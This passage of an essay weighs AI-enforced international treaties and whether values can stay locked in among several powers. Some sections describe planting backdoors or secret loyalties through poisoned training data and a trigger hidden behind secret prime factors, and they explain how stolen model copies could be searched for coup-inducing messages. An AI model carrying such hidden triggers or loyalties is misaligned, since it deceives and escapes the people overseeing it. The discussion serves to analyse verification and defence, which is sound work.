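Inspectors could also re-run some of the enforcer's work on trusted machines and compare the results, if engineers had made the computation repeatable. If they checked a random 1% of decisions, they would have a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 tampered decisions, but only a 1% chance of checking a single tampered order to attack. The parties would therefore have to check the most dangerous orders before anyone carried them out.

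Hidden aims are harder to rule out, because a party could plant them during training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger, from secret loyalties, which make it work for an attacker without needing a trigger. They report that Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents can create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If inspectors read a random million documents out of a billion, they would have about a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250, and they might not recognise it.

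Testing the finished agent would not solve this. Finnveden and colleagues note that an agent could behave badly only on inputs that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. A treacherous party could multiply two huge prime numbers, keep them secret, and train the enforcer to obey anyone who supplies both. Other parties could know the product and still be unable to find the primes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the agent whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and using tools that reveal what it is thinking.

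Each party must also be sure that no one can alter the enforcer later. The parties could run it on a small group of computers that they guard together, inside enclosures that reveal tampering, and any change would need every party's approval. Baker and colleagues list both shared computing sites and tamper-proof enclosures among the things that states still need to develop or build. The host country's army could seize a shared site. Running copies at sites in different countries would reduce this risk, but the parties would then have to decide which copy to obey if the copies disagreed.

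Finally, the parties need to know how the enforcer will interpret the treaty in unforeseen cases. They could give it thousands of imaginary disputes before signing, and consult a fresh copy when a new kind of case arose. But rivals sometimes sign a vague clause because each hopes to read it in its own way, so testing the enforcer first could make agreement less likely.

Existing research is far from meeting all four requirements. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe apply to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a small group of forbidden agents might escape notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Banerjee and Aarne concluded in June 2026 that all the main defences against tampering, including checks on training data and finished models, were still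 significantly underdeveloped. States may be able to verify some limits on large AI projects well before they can trust a shared enforcer with weapons.

### Commitments that outlast consent

A successful enforcer could keep enforcing a promise after everyone had stopped wanting it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that states might make agreements that last indefinitely, "even if both parties came to regret them". A single state could also bind itself, for example by ordering its automated forces to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would harm its own people.

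Such a threat deters only if enemies believe that the state cannot withdraw it, which also means that the state cannot correct a mistake. Suppose the system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of mistaking an accident for an attack. The state's founders might accept that risk for fifty years, when the total chance of a false retaliation is about 0.5%. Over a million years, they should expect about 100 false retaliations, assuming their civilisation survives the earlier ones.

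A treaty could let its signatories end it by unanimous agreement. Two states that both regretted their promise could then end it together, but neither could leave alone. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of signatories grows. If each of twenty states independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to end a harmful treaty, all twenty would agree only about 12% of the time. The others would have to buy the consent of any state that still benefited.

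Unanimous consent may not justify ending a treaty. Two governments might agree to lift a weapons ban that protects a third country, or a new dictator might consent on behalf of citizens who want to keep the ban. The founders could tell the enforcer to ignore such consent, but the enforcer would have to decide which governments represent their people.

### Shared flaws and stolen originals

A weakness in a stored original is also a weakness in every copy. If 100 commanders are copies that respond in the same way, a message that persuades one of them to join a coup will persuade them all. Plotters can search for such a message before they act by testing messages on a stolen copy.

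Banerjee and Aarne imagine a larger failure in 2028. Chinese intelligence plants a backdoor in an AI system that writes much of America's new software, causing it to insert subtle security flaws. The company discovers this nine months later, but by then nobody can tell which code is safe. Finnveden and colleagues are also uncertain about cybersecurity, and acknowledge that hacks might cause worldwide problems under centralised power that wouldn't occur in a more decentralised world.

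Resetting the copies would not remove a flaw they all share, because the reset would restore it. Using several separately built minds would make a shared weakness less likely, though present-day models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. The institution's staff would also disagree more, so it would lose some of the uniformity that made copying attractive.

Whoever holds the stored original can do more damage by replacing it. If a single office holds it and has a 1% chance of capture each year, it has about a 37% chance of avoiding capture for a century. The founders could instead divide control among seven offices and require five of them to approve any change. If captures were independent and each office recovered within a year, the chance of someone controlling five at once in a million years would be about 0.2%.

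As with stored data, this calculation fails if a single cause can compromise several offices. One conquering army could capture all seven, and a popular government could gradually appoint its supporters to five. Requiring all seven signatures would make capture harder, but then one lost key could prevent the keepers from repairing a serious flaw.

Inspection creates a further risk, because a rival that receives the file to look for hidden aims can also run it privately and search for arguments that change its rulings. The parties could keep the file in a shared facility and let inspectors take out only their conclusions. Hanson describes an extreme version, a sealed "safe" that two copies enter and that outputs a single bit. One side could use it to show that the other would agree if it knew some secret evidence, without revealing that evidence.

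### A weapons ban that no longer fits the weapons

Even an enforcer with no hidden aims can cause harm if its founders wrote a bad rule. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about limits on AI. Inspectors may prove that a developer stayed under the limit on training operations, but someone still has to show that this limit addresses the danger.

Suppose three powers ban nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and build an enforcer to seize them. Their treaty defines a biological weapon as a harmful living organism, a natural virus or a toxin taken from a living organism. To protect photographers and farmers, it also guarantees everyone the right to own drones lighter than a kilogram. The powers store the original version of the enforcer and require unanimous consent for any amendment.

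*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several technologies that would test these categories. One is an autonomous, insect-sized drone that could kill a person. A large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth. Another is atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products by guiding the motion of individual molecules. It could produce medicines and computer chips, but also non-biological artificial viruses. Engineers might also create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. The human immune system would have little defence against them.

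| New technology | Ruling by the treaty's wording | Ruling by its apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A hangar of insect-sized killer drones | Legal, because each weighs less than a kilogram | Illegal, because together they could kill billions |
| An artificial virus that is not biological | Legal unless it counts as a chemical weapon | Illegal if it spreads and kills like a disease |
| A machine that can print medicines or such viruses | Legal | Unclear, since a ban would also stop the medicines |
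| A small sample of mirror bacteria for research on defences | Illegal | Possibly legal under strict supervision |

An enforcer that followed the wording would leave the drones alone and seize the sample that might help researchers protect people. It might even have to stop one signatory from destroying another's drones, because the treaty protects the right to own them. Its stored original would be intact and its values would not have drifted.

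Telling the enforcer to follow the treaty's purpose would improve some of these rulings, but the three powers may have signed for different reasons. If one wanted to protect civilians, the drones clearly violate that purpose. If another wanted to preserve the military balance, it might object only when a rival had more drones. The enforcer would have to choose between these purposes, and it would have the weapons to impose its choice.

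Finnveden and colleagues reply that a system designed to prevent the use of such weapons could succeed without deciding every borderline case as its creators would, as long as it stopped every flagrant use and rarely interfered with normal life. That reply is probably adequate for a small laboratory sample, but a drone swarm large enough to kill everyone is not a borderline case, and the founders omitted it because they did not foresee it.

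A broader rule could ban anything capable of killing a million people in a day. This would cover the drones, but it could also cover large dams and factories that handle poisonous chemicals. The enforcer would then need wide discretion over ordinary industry, which some signatories had presumably hoped to avoid by listing specific weapons.

Being able to amend the treaty might not help either. If amendments needed all three states' votes, the state with the most drones could veto a ban on them. If two votes were enough, two states could use amendments to disarm the third and keep their own weapons. The treaty could be written to expire unless every signatory renewed it, but then any one of them could end the ban by refusing to renew.

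Rapid progress would make all this more urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological change in less than a decade. At that pace, if a treaty were reviewed every ten years, a change as large as the invention of nuclear weapons could happen between reviews. The treaty might not cover it, just as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but not nuclear weapons, which did not yet exist.

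The founders could make the original list permanent and let the enforcer suspend new technologies for, say, two years while the signatories negotiated. A mistaken suspension would then do limited harm. But the founders would still have to decide what happens if two years pass without agreement. If the technology becomes legal, the state that leads in it has no reason to negotiate. If the ban becomes permanent, any rival that fears the technology can keep it banned by refusing every compromise.

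## Whether values can be locked in when no single power dominates

Premise 5 is that values can last in a world with several powers and no dominant one. Whether it holds depends on what has to last. For example, three powers could keep a weapons ban in force for centuries but lose most of what their founders cared about, as each changed its religion, form of government and treatment of foreigners.

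### Three things that could last

In a world with three blocs, a monarchy, a religious state and a democracy, values could last in three senses. *Each power's own values* last if the monarchy keeps its king, the religious state its faith and the democracy its elections. *The set of values held across all powers* lasts if no bloc adopts a fourth outlook. *The rules between powers* last if the blocs keep the same borders, weapons bans and ways of settling disputes.

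Any of these can fail while the others survive. If the monarchy becomes a democracy, its own values have changed, but the world contains no new outlook. If the blocs go to war and redraw their borders, the rules have failed, although each may still be fighting for the same cause.

Global value lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, concerns only the set of values. The three outlooks here could all survive and still be locked in, even if nobody could predict which bloc would hold which in 10,000 years. The founders of the monarchy could not rely on this kind of lock-in to preserve it, because monarchy could disappear without ending the lock-in.

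Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that a distribution of power could become effectively permanent. A world in which the religious state controls 90% of all resources differs greatly from one in which it controls 5%, even though both contain the same three outlooks.

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik distinguishes shifts in power between values from changes in the values themselves. If only the shares of power shift, and nobody can predict how, a group's expected share in the distant future is roughly its share today, so promoting a value now would still have an effect on average. But if new values have replaced most of today's within 1,000 years, more power now no longer means more influence later.

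### Ten independent powers

Suppose that ten powers each have an independent 1% chance per century of losing their founding values. The chance that a particular power keeps its values for 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%. The chance that all ten do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.366)¹⁰, or about 99%.

| Years | A particular power keeps its values | All ten do | At least one does |
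|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.004% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.004% | effectively 0 | 0.04% |

Having several powers makes it more likely that some founding values survive, but less likely that all of them do. With ten powers, a 99% chance that at least one keeps its values for a million years would require each power's risk of losing them to be about one in 10,000 per century. For a 99% chance that all ten keep their values, each power's risk would have to be about one in ten million per century.

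Whether global values stay locked in also depends on what replaces the lost ones. If a power that loses its values always adopts entirely new ones, the first loss ends the lock-in. There is an even chance that this happens within about 700 years.

If such a power instead copies the values of one of the other nine, chosen at random, the lock-in never ends. About five of the ten original value systems would remain after 10,000 years, and a single one would take over after about 81,000 years on average. Luck alone would determine which one, since no system has an advantage in this example.

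Sometimes a power collapses and a new entrant takes its place. Suppose one loss in ten brings in an entrant with values from outside the original set, and the rest end in copying. There is then a 37% chance that no outside values appear in 10,000 years, but about a hundred such entrants would appear on average in a million years.

The ten powers would probably also share some risks. They might all use digital judges descended from one company's model, or encounter the same persuasive ideology. In the next table, which covers 10,000 years, each power's total risk is still about 1% per century, but part of it comes from causes that affect all ten at once.

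| Part of the risk that hits all ten powers at once | All ten keep their values | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 99% |
| A tenth | 0.01% | 90% |
| Half | 0.4% | 61% |
| All of it | 37% | 37% |

Shared risks reduce the chance that at least one set of founding values survives, because a single cause can eliminate them all. They also increase the chance that all the sets survive, because there are fewer separate accidents to avoid.

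The risk is constant in the example, but in practice it would depend on how the powers dealt with one another. They could build a joint enforcer, rely on strong defences, move apart in space or compete.

### A treaty with a joint enforcer

A joint treaty enforcer with an army stronger than those of all the signatories combined would end the multipolar world, because it could impose its will on everyone. It might still not be a dominant institution, which also needs economic superiority. If it relied on the signatories for money and chips, it could lose its strength when they cut off the supply.

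Whether an enforcer with a narrow mandate counts as a dominant power depends on whether anyone could resist it if it chose to do more. Bostrom notes that a singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only to guarantee security or some other background condition, while the people under it pursued very different goals. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi finds the boundary between a world government and close cooperation unclear. He is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789.

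An enforcer stronger than any one signatory but weaker than all of them together would leave the world multipolar. Such an enforcer would last only as long as enough signatories supported it and none outgrew it. If it began twice as strong as the strongest signatory, but its strength grew by 2% a year while the signatory's grew by 3%, the two would be equal after about 70 years. So an enforcer that could guarantee a treaty for a million years would probably have to be a dominant institution itself.

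Most treaties would fix rules between powers and leave each free to change its own values. To lock in the whole set of values, a treaty would have to forbid new ones inside the member states. Austria, Prussia and Russia tried something similar in 1820, declaring that they would reverse dangerous revolutions in other countries, by force if necessary. An Austrian army crushed the revolution in Naples the following year. But Britain rejected the principle, and in 1827 Russia itself joined Britain and France in destroying a fleet that the Ottoman sultan was using against Greek rebels. Digital enforcers might have applied the principle more consistently than the tsar did, but the powers would first have had to agree on which revolutions to reverse.

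Without an enforcer, even rational powers can find it hard to keep a bargain. In an example from Assadi, two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest.

Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums as security. He suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. A deposit deters a violation only if the violator stands to lose more than it gains, so it would not stop a power that expected to conquer the world. Someone would also have to hold the money safely for as long as the treaty lasted.

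Communities sometimes cooperate without an outside enforcer. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Assadi presents this as evidence that cooperation does not always need a government, and points to the international campaign against ozone-depleting gases as a case involving states. But the fishers could easily see a boat in the wrong place, whereas a change in the values of a rival's digital minds may stay hidden for years.

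### Defence that is cheaper than attack

A power that can defend itself with few enough resources can keep its way of life without keeping up with its rivals. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the fertile land on the continents, but they could not displace the Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean before ships could reach them. Assadi suggests that future technology could protect other uncompetitive ways of life the way distance protected the islanders'. He also notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the South's political influence.

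The advantage defenders need depends on how unequal the powers become. Suppose one unit of defence can stop *k* units of attack, and all powers spend the same share of their resources on their forces. One of ten equal powers can then hold off any single rival if *k* is above 1, and all nine rivals together if *k* is above 9.

Suppose that *k* is 20 and two powers start equal, but the defender's economy grows by 10% a year and the attacker's by 11%. The defender is safe for about 330 years. Raising *k* to 1,000 extends this only to about 760 years. A fixed advantage therefore gives lasting safety only if the gap between the powers stops widening. Nuclear deterrence is less sensitive to that gap, because a small arsenal can do unacceptable damage to an attacker of any size.

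The advantage could also disappear suddenly. According to Assadi, a nuclear power that learned to block its rivals' missiles might be able to conquer the world. If every country could block them, the one with the best conventional forces might conquer the world instead.

Even perfect defences would protect a power only from conquest. The values of its digital minds could still drift, and its citizens could still convert to a foreign religion or envy a richer neighbour.

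Strong defences would also make it harder to fix the values of the world as a whole. If a democracy can't be invaded, other powers can't stop it from voting for an entirely new outlook. Global value lock-in would then require every power to fix its own values voluntarily, or at least to choose only among existing values, so a single power that remained open to new ideas could prevent it.

### Separate expansion into space

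Powers can also escape competition by moving out of one another's reach. In one example of lock-in from Finnveden and colleagues, many independent groups send colonists in different directions until worldwide coordination becomes permanently impossible. The powers could then no longer agree on new rules, but each could keep spreading its own values. If two colonies of the same power later met and had developed different customs, they could settle their differences using an algorithm stored before departure.

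Bostrom notes that several singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. Each region could then have its own dominant institution, and Finnveden and colleagues' argument about such institutions would apply to each region separately. This is the clearest way for several value systems to last for an extremely long time.

The powers would first have to survive until their regions were out of each other's reach. A signal can cross our galaxy in about 100,000 years, and a fast fleet would take only somewhat longer, so powers that shared the galaxy would remain within each other's reach. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies beyond reach. Until then, the powers would need defences strong enough to hold their territory.

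They would also have to get through the period before they left. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that the first country or company to exploit resources in space might gain up to a billion times the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow and dominate the others without military action. Restrictions on seizing such resources might prevent this, but someone would have to enforce them, which brings back the problem of the joint enforcer.

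Sending out more colonies protects a set of values from extinction, but it also creates more places where those values could change. If ten powers each founded 100,000 colonies, and each colony had a one in a million chance of ever changing its values, the chance that none would change would be about 37%. A colony that changed could not convert regions it was unable to reach, but Earth's descendants would still hold a wider range of values than before.

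Alien civilisations could also end the arrangement. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects a power that dominated Earth's civilisation to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also think first contact is probably billions of years away. They think each civilisation's values could survive the encounter if nobody can invade occupied territory, but otherwise consider the outcome hard to predict.

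### Open competition

Values could also become fixed without anyone agreeing to fix them. Hanson accuses MacAskill of confusing two processes in *What We Owe the Future*. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and suppresses every deviation. In the other, competition in a stable environment gradually selects the "fittest" values, which then remain the most common.

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition shapes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming, which no one chose for humanity and which left early farmers more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Such a future can still be locked in. In one possibility he describes, an equilibrium lasts indefinitely once technology stops changing.

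Competition can fix values only if conditions stay the same for long enough. In the earlier example of two lineages, the faster one needed 508 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. If a new technology reversed its advantage every fifty years, it might never reach half. Assadi argues that rapid technological change now prevents the most competitive institutions from displacing the rest, and that they would have time to do so if progress slowed. Among rivals, technological stagnation therefore gives selection time to eliminate the founders' values, whereas under a dominant institution it protects them.

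Assadi acknowledges that many uncompetitive practices survive today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers nuclear power generally safer. Constitutions and religions can also last for centuries without being especially useful in competition. But he warns that such choices may depend on modern wealth. If economic growth reached its limits while populations kept growing, people struggling to survive could make fewer of them.

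He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If one of these is necessary, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no government) × P(no cooperation, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts each of these probabilities at 60% should give an evolutionary future at least a 22% chance, provided that humanity doesn't first die out or lose control to AI systems. Assadi wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future, but he doesn't recommend particular numbers.

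The bound depends on the assumption that no fourth safeguard exists. Assadi doesn't count the patient agents that Shulman and Christiano describe as a fourth, because he thinks they could safely turn to their real aims only behind the strong defences he has already listed.

Competition also need not produce a single winner. Tomasik points out that countries may band together against one that looks likely to dominate them all. Larger powers would then be less likely to keep growing, so several value systems could survive. He adds that weaker countries can also decide to join the leader instead.

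### Whether values might settle by default

Several powers could in principle meet the four conditions under which Finnveden and colleagues speculate that values might stabilise by default. They call this combination of conditions "not very unlikely", and it is their most direct suggestion of how premise 5 might be true.

One condition for lock-in is technological maturity, the point at which people have invented all the major technologies. New inventions could then no longer shift power from one set of values to another. But the earlier rise of farming and printing suggests that values could change a great deal before then. Finnveden and colleagues also count new methods of social organisation as technologies, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that none remained to be invented. Maturity would also create the stable conditions necessary for competition to finish selecting among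 values, so it helps to preserve existing values only if they compete equally well.

Another condition is that people stop dying of old age, so that new generations no longer replace them. But even if nobody died, a growing population would still include newcomers. At 1% growth a year, half the population would always be younger than about 70. Newcomers who were exact copies of existing minds would start with the same values, but children or newly designed minds might not. Immortal individuals can also change their values.

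The third condition is that people can easily give AI systems any goal and keep it stable. Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2014, which Tomasik discusses. Children and employees often disagree with their parents and bosses, but machines might adopt their owners' values much more faithfully. If machines did most of the work, more income would also go to owners and less to workers with values of their own. Someone who owned 1% of the world's resources might then keep 1% of the influence as the economy grew.

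Tomasik replies that investors choose different companies, and some choose badly. Suppose luck raises or lowers each power's wealth by about 10% every decade. After 1,000 years, a power whose luck was one standard deviation better than average would be about seven times as rich as one whose luck was one standard deviation worse. After 10,000 years, it would be more than 500 times as rich. Christiano agrees that shares would stay the same only in expectation. Powers could reduce this effect if they all invested in the whole world economy, but one that took larger risks and won would still pull ahead.

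Keeping the goal stable may also be harder when rivals are racing. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI system that changes itself a billion times without proving each change safe is practically certain to go wrong. If each change had an independent one in 100 million chance of altering the system's values, the chance that they would survive a billion changes unaltered would be about 0.005%. Tomasik doubts that such proofs will be possible for the opaque learning systems that now seem the most likely route to general AI. In a world with several powers, he expects pressure to improve these systems quickly, even if that makes their goals less reliable.

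If alignment were easy, new values would be as easy to install as old ones. Tomasik notes that engineers can edit a computer's goals and design far more quickly than evolution can alter a brain. He thinks the arrival of advanced AI might speed up drift unless people worked hard to preserve existing goals.

The remaining condition is that AI systems are equally good at gaining power and resources whatever their final goals. Even that would not be enough, because values also affect how much power an agent wants. A state content with one planet will stop expanding before a state that wants every star, even if its digital minds are just as capable.

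Values affect alliances too. Christiano acknowledges that if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might work together to stamp it out. Tomasik adds that Germany's losses in the Second World War were partly a result of the Third Reich's atrocious values. Competition would be neutral only if rivals were equally willing to trade with, protect and tolerate one another whatever their goals. That is much less likely than rivals being equally good at building factories or weapons.

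Finnveden and colleagues make a more general argument that does not depend on these four conditions. They point out that if a society has some fixed chance of becoming stable every year, it will probably do so eventually. Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls around until it falls into a hole. The argument works for a single society that is much less likely to leave the stable state than to enter it, but with ten powers, all ten must be stable at the same time. If each independently has a 1% chance per century of entering the stable state and a 0.1% chance of leaving it, each is stable about 91% of the time in the long run, but all ten are stable together only about 39% of the time.

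### Whether several powers would remain

The case for global lock-in is stronger if one power eventually dominates. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nations and international institutions. Assadi notes the same trend but replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would also leave most of the Earth's habitable future to its successors.

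Uneven growth could bring about such a government. Assadi reports that the industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. But Britain's economy grew about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would raise a country from 15% to only about 76%. That might still be enough to defeat all other countries combined, unless they had a strong defensive advantage or joined forces before the leader grew so large.

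In passages that Hanson quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that conquest may well be the most likely way for a single set of values to become dominant, and suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes as contentious the idea that societies are plastic early on and rigid later.

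Hanson thinks that only one scenario in MacAskill's book could produce a permanent takeover, in which a single AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations could regulate that competition.

MacAskill's later position depends less on a takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists six developments that could have extremely persistent effects:

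- institutions enforced by general AI
- a global concentration of power
- widespread settlement of space
- the first immortal beings
- widespread design of new beings
- the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways

Of these, only a global concentration of power might require one dominant power. In Forethought's longer essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, which would be far short of complete lock-in. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or loss of control to AI.

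Tomasik is more doubtful that values will last, finding it very unclear whether a future civilisation will preserve its goals and leaning towards thinking this is hard. A society with many interacting parts may have no single goal to preserve, because its overall behaviour changes with the balance between its members. A world government could try to give every digital mind the same goal, and constant surveillance and the ability to edit rebellious minds might make it more successful than past totalitarian states. But Tomasik thinks values may drift so far before such a government exists that the ones it preserves will be almost completely alien to people today.

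These views are more compatible than they seem. Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, though he doubts that technology would end competition between societies. Tomasik grants that goals might eventually become fixed, and Hanson grants that competition might fix them. They disagree mostly about whether the values that last will be ones someone today chose.

MacAskill claims that events this century will predictably affect how good the future is, which requires some effects of present choices to last. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments for persistence surprisingly robust, but objects that he gives no evidence for a predictable effect on the future's expected value. For example, a treaty that permanently gave each of ten powers a tenth of all reachable space would rule out many possible futures, both good and bad. Whether it improved the future on average would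 depend on what the powers did with their shares and what would have happened without the treaty.
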